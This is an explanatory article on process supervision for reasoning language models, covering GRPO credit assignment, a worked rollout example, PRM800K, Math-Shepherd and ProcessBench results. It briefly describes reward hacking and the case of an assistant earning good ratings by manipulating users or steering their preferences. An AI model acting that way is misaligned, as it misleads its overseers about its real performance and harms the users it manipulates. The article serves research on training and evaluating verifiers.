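# Limits of process supervision based on human labels, separate reward models and fixed step labels

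## Credit assignment and the usual sources of step labels

Process supervision trains a language model, or a model that grades its work, with feedback on each step of an attempt. Outcome supervision uses feedback on the final result alone. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives two main reasons for preferring process supervision. It shows exactly where an attempt went wrong, and it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

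Most training of reasoning models nevertheless relies on outcomes, because they are easy to check. But judging the whole attempt gives little information about its parts. Working out how much each part contributed to the success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. The problem is much older than language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the name to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. The problem is still far from settled, and Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way of dividing credit for an outcome among a language model's actions.

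Accurate feedback on every step would make credit assignment much easier. Step-level feedback usually comes from human annotators, a separately trained scoring model, or labels that developers make once and don't update.

### Training on the final answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that takes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token. The text so far, including the prompt, is the *state*, and producing the next token is the *action*. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that each new state is the old state with one token added, so a researcher can return to any point in an attempt by feeding the partial text back into the model, which can't be done with a physical robot in mid-fall.

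In each round of training, the policy produces several attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less so. For maths and code, the checker can be a short program. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rules that matched answers, executed code and checked the format of the output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a program that reads the final answer from a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary and compares the result with the reference answer, but does not check the working above the box.

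A score of this kind is an *outcome reward*. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write it as a reward of zero at every token except the last. Process supervision works with *steps*, which are larger than tokens, such as a line of a solution or one action of a software agent. Formatting mostly determines where a step ends. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, split solutions at each new line, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split them at blank lines.

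The optimiser still needs some way to turn final scores into a weight for each token. A popular choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of attempts at the same problem (64 of them in the original experiments). Attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, which is 1 or 0 if the checker only looks at the answer, and every token in that attempt then gets the same weight:

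weight = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive weight makes the token more probable in that context, and a negative weight makes it less probable. PPO, an older method, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict at each token how well the attempt is going. This network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO omits it to save memory and computation, but as a result gives every token in an attempt the same weight.

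GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since each reward then equals the mean. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This filter discards problems the policy cannot yet solve, including those it almost solved. Later refinements of GRPO change the normalisation, update limits and sampling, but they still rely mainly on the final outcome, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

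### A worked example

One example is a problem shown in a screenshot of the labelling interface that Lightman and colleagues used. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that is equivalent to 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The answer is 14. The faulty attempt below and all its counts are invented.

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
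4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

The error is in line 4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, but the attempt doubled only the 3x. Line 5 follows correctly from line 4. An outcome checker compares 7 with 14 and returns a reward of 0.

Next, we cut the attempt off at each point and let the policy finish it eight times from there. Each sampled continuation to the end is a *rollout*. The *value* of a point is the chance of final success if this policy continues from there, and we estimate it by the share of rollouts that reach 14. The *advantage* of a step is the value just after it minus the value just before it.

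| Point in the attempt | Successful rollouts (of 8) | Value | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 6 | 6/8 | – |
| After step 1: call the numerator x | 6 | 6/8 | 0 |
| After step 2: denominator 3x − 7 | 7 | 7/8 | +1/8 |
| After step 3: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 7 | 7/8 | 0 |
| After step 4: 5x = 6x − 7 | 1 | 1/8 | −6/8 |
| After step 5: x = 7 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 |

The policy usually solves this problem, and the attempt was going well until step 4. After step 4, one rollout in eight still recovered, perhaps by putting 7 back into the fraction, getting 7/14 and noticing that this is not 2/5. Step 5 removed that chance of recovery.

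The advantages add up to 0 + 1/8 + 0 − 6/8 − 1/8 = −6/8, which is the final reward, 0, minus the starting value, 6/8. The two match because every value in between is added as the end of one step and subtracted as the start of the next, so it cancels. The total is therefore fixed by the starting value and the final reward, and assigning more of the blame to step 4 means assigning less to other steps. Schulman and colleagues use the same telescoping sum in a more general form.

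GRPO handles the same attempt differently. Suppose the attempt is one of two wrong answers in a group of eight. The mean reward is 6/8, so every token in the attempt gets 0 − 6/8 = −6/8 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This equals the earlier total, but GRPO applies all of it to every line instead of dividing it among them. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives every token a weight of −1.73. "The denominator is 3x − 7", which was correct and if anything improved the policy's chances, is therefore pushed down as strongly as the incorrect multiplication.

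Eight rollouts are a small sample, though. The +1/8 for step 2 comes from one extra success, and the standard error of such a difference is about 0.19, so with real data it could easily be chance. The drop of 6/8 at step 4 is more than four standard errors. Rollouts are therefore much better for detecting a blunder than for measuring a small improvement.

### What averaging over attempts can recover

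GRPO can learn which steps matter because training compares many attempts. In the group of eight, each right attempt gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and the eight weights sum to zero. If all eight begin by calling the numerator x, and are about equally long, their effects on that line cancel. The line 5x = 6x − 7 appears only in wrong attempts, so nothing offsets its penalty. Over enough attempts, the penalty concentrates on the faulty line.

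Schulman and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. Weighting every action by the total reward gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which the policy should move, but the estimate gets noisier as the attempt gets longer, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. Weighting each action by its advantage gives almost the lowest noise possible, but the true advantages are unknown and must also be estimated.

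Credit assignment gets harder as attempts get longer. According to Zhang, a grade-school problem takes around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's attempts at problems from the AIME, a hard school competition, average around 23,000. In one set-up for training software agents, attempts averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In each case, a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information. If an agent makes a wrong tool call at the third turn, the dozens of sensible actions that follow receive the same penalty. The cancelling described above also becomes less reliable, because two attempts of that length have few lines in common.

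Outcome-only methods still often perform well, as Kazemnejad and colleagues acknowledge, so the case for step-level feedback has to be more specific than saying that one score is too little. Setlur and colleagues point out that if a developer computes the policy's own step advantages perfectly and adds them to the outcome reward as a bonus, the update points in the same direction on average as before, because the standard method already weights actions by noisy estimates of their advantages. Step-level feedback can therefore help either by reducing the noise or by adding information that the policy's own successes and failures do not contain, such as a person's judgement or a different model's success rate.

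### Correct steps and steps that help

Step 4 of the example seems easy to label because it is wrong and it ruined the attempt. For the other steps, judging whether the step is correct gives a different label from judging how it affected the attempt.

Steps 1 and 3 are correct, but their advantage is zero because the policy would have written something equivalent anyway. This seems to be typical. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. Step 5 is valid algebra, since x = 7 follows from 5x = 6x − 7, but it is false as a statement about the fraction. An annotator needs instructions about which of these to mark, while the advantage is −1/8 either way.

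A wrong step can also help. For example, a policy might guess that the numerator is 7, test it, get 1/2 instead of 2/5, and then set up the equation carefully because of the mismatch. If the policy is prone to algebra mistakes, the wrong guess may raise its chance of reaching the correct answer, 14.

Researchers disagree about what a step-level score should measure. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues hold that a model for process supervision should judge only whether the current step is correct. They consider a model that predicts future success to be a different kind, a value model, and warn against training either kind on data made for the other. Setlur and colleagues argue against what they call the conventional belief in correctness. They say the score should measure progress, because the aim of training is to reach right answers and a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even mistaken steps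 to find one. Lightman and colleagues used both criteria, instructing their annotators to label a step "positive" only if it was correct and also moved the solution forward.

Much of this dispute is about what the step labels are for. Relying on the reasoning itself, or finding the mistake in a long proof, requires labels that measure correctness. A score based on the chance of success need not penalize two errors that cancel and leave the correct answer, 14. Labels should measure contribution when the goal is a higher rate of right answers from a limited training budget, since rewarding 23,000 tokens of correct remarks that don't advance the solution would teach the policy very little.

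Whether 5x = 6x − 7 follows from step 3 depends only on algebra, but the step's advantage also depends on the policy, so it can change during training. If the policy learned to substitute its answers back into the problem, five rollouts in eight might recover from the slip instead of one. The advantage of step 4 would then shrink from −6/8 to −2/8, with every earlier value unchanged. A measure of contribution is *on-policy* if it comes from attempts by the current policy. Any other measure of contribution describes an earlier version of the model or a different model.

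### Where the labels come from

A *step label* is a recorded judgement of one step, used mainly to train a *verifier*, meaning any model or program that judges steps or solutions. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole attempt is correct, while a *process reward model* (PRM) learns to score each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic way to train a PRM. The model reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training penalises the distance between that number and the label.

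Step scores often have to be combined into one score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which treats each score as the probability that the step is correct. If a PRM gave the five lines of the fraction attempt 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, the product would be about 0.06, so one low step score is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

Developers use these scores mainly for *best-of-N* selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the policy writes N attempts and the developer keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. With a perfect verifier, a policy that solves a problem with probability *p* would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so a policy that is right one time in ten would reach 57 per cent with eight attempts. Real verifiers do worse. In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores serve as rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version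 in which a PRM scores every step of every attempt in the group, the scores are put on a common scale, and each token's weight is the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. Reinforcement learning needs a more reliable verifier than selection does, because best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, while training moves it towards whatever scores well, including anything that scores well by mistake. Raising the reward without getting better at the task is called *reward hacking*.

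People are the most direct source of step labels. An annotator can read line 4, see the undoubled 7 and mark the line wrong without sampling any rollouts. But people cannot label steps as fast as training produces them. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each, so one pass through the questions produces about 9.2 million attempts.

A separately trained PRM gets around the shortage of labels by predicting them for attempts that no annotator has seen. It is uncertain how well it can do this, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and any training set covers a vanishing share of them. Pan and colleagues add that during training the policy produces text less and less like the examples the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

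Step labels are usually a fixed set, collected at one time from the attempts of models available then. People may have written them, as with the PRM800K dataset, or a program may have computed them from the share of rollouts that succeed after each step, in which case they are called *Monte Carlo labels*.

The three sources are usually stages of one pipeline, in which people or a program label some attempts, a PRM learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the PRM. Suppose the fraction attempt was among those labelled, with line 4 marked wrong. The PRM may have learned that forgetting to double the second term is an error, or only that "6x − 7" is usually wrong in this kind of problem. It would give this attempt the same score either way. The policy soon stops making this mistake and makes new ones, and the PRM can score those only by what it learned from the earlier labels.

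## PRM800K: step labels written by people

In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in a language model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Lightman and colleagues used them to train a PRM, which picked correct solutions out of a large pool more reliably than an ORM did. This seemed to contradict an earlier result from DeepMind. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had compared process and outcome supervision on school mathematics and found nearly the same rate of wrong answers with both.

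### How people labelled the steps

Every solution in PRM800K came from one model, a version of GPT-4 that Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned to write one step per line. Labellers saw the problem and its correct final answer, then judged the solution step by step. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

The written instructions defined three labels. A step was *neutral* if it was correct, reasonable in its context and easy to check. It was *positive* if it also moved the solution forward, and *negative* in all other cases. The paper's main text describes *neutral* slightly differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion or a subtly misleading remark. A misleading remark is hard to call reasonable, so labellers may not have used the neutral label consistently.

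In the first phase, the model offered several alternatives for each next step, and labellers could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made no progress, and labellers spent a lot of time on them. The first phase produced only about 5 per cent of the data. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and the labeller stopped at the first negative step.

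The second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote many solutions per problem, the best PRM so far ranked them, and the labellers received the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The PRM must have misscored at least one step in each, so labelling them should improve it more than labelling obvious mistakes. After each round, they retrained the PRM on all the labels collected. Choosing what to label by how much the model is likely to learn from it is called *active learning*. As a result, 13 per cent of the solutions in the second phase ended in a right answer, compared with 85 per cent in the first.

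Before the second phase, each candidate labelled 30 questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only candidates who agreed with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time could take part. The researchers also added 10 to 20 test problems to every round and removed labellers whose work fell too far in quality.

The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, Lightman and colleagues dropped the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers could not judge. That left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or ten to eleven labels per solution on average.

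### The fraction problem under these rules

The table shows the labels that a careful labeller following the instructions would probably give the faulty attempt from the worked example, next to the advantages estimated from rollouts in that example.

| Step | PRM800K label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1: call the numerator x | positive | 0 |
| 2: denominator 3x − 7 | positive | +1/8 |
| 3: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | positive | 0 |
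| 4: 5x = 6x − 7 | negative | −6/8 |
| 5: x = 7 | none | −1/8 |

For locating a mistake, labels like these are about as good as feedback gets.

However, the labels do not measure how much each step mattered. Line 4 would be labeled negative whether the policy recovered from it one time in eight or seven times in eight. The PRM's score does not measure this either. A score of 0.10 for line 4 means the PRM assigns a low probability to the line being correct, and an equally obvious but harmless slip would get the same score.

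Only the neutral label comes close to recording whether a step contributes to the solution. If the attempt had included the line "2/5 is already in lowest terms", a labeller would have marked it neutral, since it is true but doesn't help. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions with neutral steps counted as either good or bad, and combined the step scores by either product or minimum. The four combinations gave solve rates between 77.4 and 78.2 per cent on the test problems, so how neutral steps were counted hardly mattered for choosing among finished solutions. It could matter more in training, if neutral steps earned reward.

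Line 5 has no label because labelling stopped at the first mistake, in line 4. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to keep the cost down and to make the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. Both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the position of the first mistake.

The drawback is that the labels contain nothing about recovery from mistakes. Suppose the attempt had continued with a test of x = 7, which showed that 7/14 is not 2/5, and had then returned to line 4 and finished with 14. The labels would still end at line 4. The PRM's low score for that line would also lower the score of the whole solution, even though its answer is right.

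### Results on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM on 500 MATH problems kept out of its training data. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the one the PRM chose had the right final answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased. The PRM also did best on more than 200 questions from recent school and college-entry exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. With 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9 per cent right, against 63.8 for the ORM and 61.3 for majority voting.

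These figures measure how well the PRM selects solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study, so the model that wrote the solutions was never trained with the PRM, and the PRM was never tested on a policy that was changing in response to its scores. The same model had also written the solutions used to train the PRM. Even the test on new exam questions therefore doesn't show how well the PRM would judge a different model's solutions.

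The comparison with the ORM was also not quite fair. The ORM had learned from about ten times as many solutions, picked at random, while the PRM's solutions were selected with active learning. Repeating the experiment under equal conditions would have taken far more human labels than Lightman and colleagues could afford, so they used the large PRM instead of people to label solutions for much smaller models. They trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions. The first set learned from the large PRM's step labels, again only up to the first error. The second learned from the large PRM's label for the whole solution, and the third learned only from whether the final answer was right.

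The models with step labels did best at every amount of data, followed by those with whole-solution verdicts. This result separates the two advantages of process supervision, which the main comparison combined. Whole-solution verdicts beat the answer check because they reject bad reasoning behind a right answer, and step labels did better still because they also locate the error.

Lightman and colleagues used the same set-up to test active learning. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and they built training sets in which 80 per cent were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers and the rest were the highest-scoring of those left over. By comparing the slopes of the trend lines for selected and random solutions, they estimated that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

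The figure applies to labels from a model, and nobody repeated the comparison with labels from people. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the small PRM that selected solutions as labels came in, as they had done over the ten rounds of PRM800K. Training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better. The evidence therefore supports choosing convincing wrong solutions to label, but not the repeated retraining used in PRM800K.

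### Right answers and bad reasoning in school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained an outcome-based policy on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and a process-based policy to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. When each policy answered by majority vote over 96 samples, the outcome-based policy got 23.5 per cent of the problems wrong and the process-based policy got 22.3 per cent wrong. When an ORM helped choose the answer, the error rates fell to 16.6 and 14.8 per cent.

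Neither policy in that comparison had used step labels. To collect them, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, then counted every step before it as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect. In the fraction attempt, "x = 7" would therefore be labelled incorrect, whereas PRM800K leaves it blank. A major mistake could also be a true statement that had to be undone before the solution could succeed, so these labels combine a step's correctness with the solution's chance of success. A PRM trained on them reduced the process-based policy's error to 14.1 per cent, only slightly below the 14.8 per cent with the ORM.

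The reasoning behind the right answers differed much more. Uesato and colleagues measured the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contained at least one wrong step. When an ORM was used to select solutions, this share was 12.4 per cent for the outcome-based policy and 4.4 per cent for the process-based policy. When the PRM was used with the process-based policy, it was 3.5 per cent. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-based policy wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12.

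These percentages are uncertain because raters often disagreed about errors. Two people rated each solution, and the outcome-based policy's 12.4 per cent is an average over raters. Counting only the errors that both raters found gives 2.1 per cent, while counting those that either rater found gives 22.8 per cent. For the process-based policy with the ORM, the corresponding figures are 0.6 and 8.3 per cent. The outcome-based policy does worse by both methods, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which method is used.

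Uesato and colleagues also found that an ORM can learn something about steps without step labels. Its predictions partway through a solution matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcomes it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Rewarding the outcome-based policy with the ORM's scores, instead of for right answers alone, cut its share of flawed solutions from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. By contrast, an assistant may well get good ratings by manipulating its users.

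Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues trained the policy with their PRM. The policy generated 96 candidates at each step, and the PRM selected the best one. They then trained the policy on the finished solutions. The final error rates were 12.9 per cent for answers and 3.8 per cent for reasoning, compared with 12.7 and 3.4 per cent when the same policy was trained with an ORM, so the step labels brought no visible benefit.

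Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to scale. In their experiments with small models, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and more process supervision did better. DeepMind's numbers fit this explanation. Its PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, while the ORM had 96 samples for each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. The PRM also started from the ORM's weights, so it was likely to behave similarly.

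Scale is probably not the only explanation, though. MATH is much harder than GSM8K, and Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels are especially useful on hard problems. When nearly every solution contains an error, marking one more as wrong gives a reward model very little information. Their scaling curves all come from MATH, so they can't separate the effect of more labels from that of harder problems.

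### The cost of human judgement

Uesato and colleagues also give a reason for using process feedback that is unrelated to test scores. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction can earn more by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users judge each action separately, changing their preferences later brings no extra reward for the earlier action. But this works only if users understand the actions. For example, a developer can train a chip-layout program by measuring power consumption and area, but judging individual placements takes detailed knowledge of chip design.

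It seems to follow that annotators will limit supervision once models reason better than they do. Drawing on earlier literature, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that people cannot keep up with the amount of material models generate, and that on tasks near or beyond expert level, people may need a model's help to find the errors at all. The evidence is much better for the first point, which is about time, than for the second, which is about ability.

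*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how long it takes people to label steps. Mathematicians, most with graduate training, judged every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. The 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or over 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. That includes three rounds of review, and a less careful protocol would take less time. Still, at this rate a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. Monte Carlo labels don't require this labor because a program computes them from rollouts.

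Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, a 2025 method that collects human labels only where the automatic signals are uncertain. Like the selection in PRM800K, this makes each hour of labeling more useful, but annotators still have to judge each selected step unaided.

### Whether annotators are a ceiling

Annotators' ability was already a problem in school mathematics. The workshop version of the DeepMind study, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, reports that only 21 of 91 candidates were accepted as annotators. To qualify, they had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21. The remaining annotators agreed on the position of the first mistake 92 per cent of the time, but this figure is slightly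 inflated because the researchers had used the same problems to decide whom to remove.

On solutions with a right final answer, annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time about whether the reasoning was sound. That sounds almost as good, but most of these solutions were sound, so two people who usually answered "correct" would agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

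The study reports a kappa of 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80 per cent agreement. For the position of the first mistake, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues explain that mistakes can be quite subtle when the answer is right. This is a problem for process supervision, because human labels should add most when the answer is right but the reasoning is bad.

Experts agree surprisingly well on much harder material. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58 per cent of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85 per cent. Their agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, and none of the 20 language models in the study agreed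 with the human grades that closely.

The models look stronger when they only have to judge whether a proof is correct. According to *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders agreed on 90.4 per cent of the proofs that two of them marked. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3 per cent of a test set in a single pass, and on 90.8 per cent by majority vote over several passes. The human figure comes from a different selection of proofs, so the small differences mean little.

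None of this shows that annotators have reached the limit of their ability. In a study by Pandit and colleagues, annotators found fault with 780 of the 1,860 steps written by leading models of 2025. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general identity after establishing it at a single point. The annotators objected, but a fairly strong open model checking the same proof missed the error.

But Pandit and colleagues gave their expert annotators official solutions, and the experts who graded the olympiad proofs had reference solutions and marking schemes. Annotators checking a model's work on an unsolved problem would have no solution or marking scheme to consult.

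Agreement between graders is also a poor way to detect a ceiling. Two graders who both miss a subtle flaw agree perfectly, so agreement could rise as models' errors became too subtle for people to see. Scoring models against human verdicts has the same weakness, because a model that correctly flags a flaw the humans missed is marked wrong. A better test would use errors whose position is known in advance. Ospanov and colleagues made their 48 solutions roughly this way, by planting errors in correct proofs, but they used them to test models. Giving annotators such proofs without the reference solutions, and making the errors gradually subtler, would measure the ceiling directly.

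If annotators do reach their limit, a model could point out suspicious steps to them. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is weak evidence that checking is easier than solving, because a checker that approved every step would match the share written correctly, and one that caught slightly more errors than it falsely reported would exceed it. The weaker models in the study did approve nearly everything, so an annotator who relied on one of them would get no warning about most of the errors.

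## Math-Shepherd and Qwen: step labels computed from sampled continuations

When a problem has a known answer, a program can label each step of a solution by counting how many continuations sampled from that step reach the answer, without evaluating the step's reasoning. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained process reward models on such labels and used no human step labels.

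The method uses computing time instead of annotators' time, and many developers of open PRMs adopted it. In 2025, however, Alibaba's Qwen team found that PRMs trained this way were much worse at finding mistakes than a PRM trained on a smaller amount of data from PRM800K, though slightly better at picking out right answers.

### Hard and soft labels

Wang and colleagues call the model that finishes the solutions the *completer*. For each step, the completer writes N rollouts, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. The counts can become a label in two ways:

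hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

soft label = number of successful rollouts / N

The soft label is the same value estimate used in the worked example. The table shows the results of both rules for the faulty fraction attempt, using the same eight rollouts per step.

| Step | Successful rollouts (of 8) | Soft label | Hard label | PRM800K label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
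| 1: call the numerator x | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | positive |
| 2: denominator 3x − 7 | 7 | 0.88 | 1 | positive |
| 3: x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 7 | 0.88 | 1 | positive |
| 4: 5x = 6x − 7 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | negative |
| 5: x = 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Under the hard rule, line 4 counts as correct because one rollout in eight recovered from its mistake. The error label falls on line 5 instead, even though the algebra there is valid. The soft labels do show the drop at line 4.

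Using more rollouts makes this worse. If each rollout from line 4 succeeds with probability 1/8, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (7/8)ᴺ, which is 41 per cent with four rollouts, 66 per cent with eight and 88 per cent with sixteen. But using fewer rollouts makes the opposite mistake more likely. If the completer succeeds only one time in twenty from a correct step in a hard problem, all eight rollouts fail 66 per cent of the time, and the step gets a 0.

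Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched the human ones 86 per cent of the time at N = 4 rollouts and less often as N grew, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. The team trained on hard labels anyway, because these fit ordinary language-model training without changes to the model, and found that the choice made little difference to the finished verifier.

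Rollouts take a lot of compute, since every step of every solution needs its own set. *OmegaPRM*, a method from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), needs fewer because it locates the error by binary search. It tests the middle of a wrong solution first. If some rollouts succeed from there, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches them for errors in turn, whereas the simpler method discards them. These changes don't make the labels more accurate. In the fraction attempt, the search would test line 3, then line 4, find a successful rollout from both, and put the error at line 5 as before.

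### What Math-Shepherd achieved

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems, using eight rollouts per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer. They then used their PRM to select one of 256 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used for testing. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated the solutions, the PRM's selection was correct for 44.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 40.4 per cent for an ORM and 39.4 per cent for majority voting. The margin was smaller with a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the PRM scored 47.0 per cent, the ORM 45.3 per cent and majority voting 45.4 per cent.

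The PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large, and that GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, which look different from those of the open models in their test. So this result doesn't show that rollout labels are more accurate than human ones.

Wang and colleagues also used a PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on MATH from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent with an ORM. But the PRM was no longer useful for selecting the trained model's solutions. Before training, selection with the PRM gave the right answer on 37.3 per cent of the test problems, compared with 35.1 per cent for majority voting. After training, the figures were 41.1 and 42.3 per cent. They think the original PRM was not good enough to supervise the stronger model.

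### ProcessBench

All these results measure final answers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a model can find mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. Twelve open models wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

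Three experts labelled each solution. They had reference solutions, because without them they hesitated over the harder problems. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30 per cent, so the benchmark is missing many of the cases that were hardest to judge.

A model under test must name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its score on each of the four subsets combines two accuracies:

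F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions × accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

This punishes a model that approves everything. One PRM in the Qwen comparison judged 95 per cent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions rightly, but found the error in only 4 per cent of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 7.7. (The name is a little misleading, since F1 usually combines precision and recall.)

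### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of step labels. Two were existing datasets, the human-labeled PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's published data. They made the other two by labeling 860,000 solutions of their own in two ways, once from eight rollouts per step and once by asking a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge each step. The best-of-8 column below gives each PRM's average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks when it chose among eight solutions.

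| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | – | – | 66.2 |

The top three rows on ProcessBench appear in reverse order on best-of-8, but the reversal between the human labels and the Qwen rollout labels is less convincing. The human labels lead by 16.4 points on ProcessBench and trail by only 1.0 on best-of-8. About two thirds of that deficit comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math, where the human labels scored 37.1 and the Qwen labels 41.9. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote.

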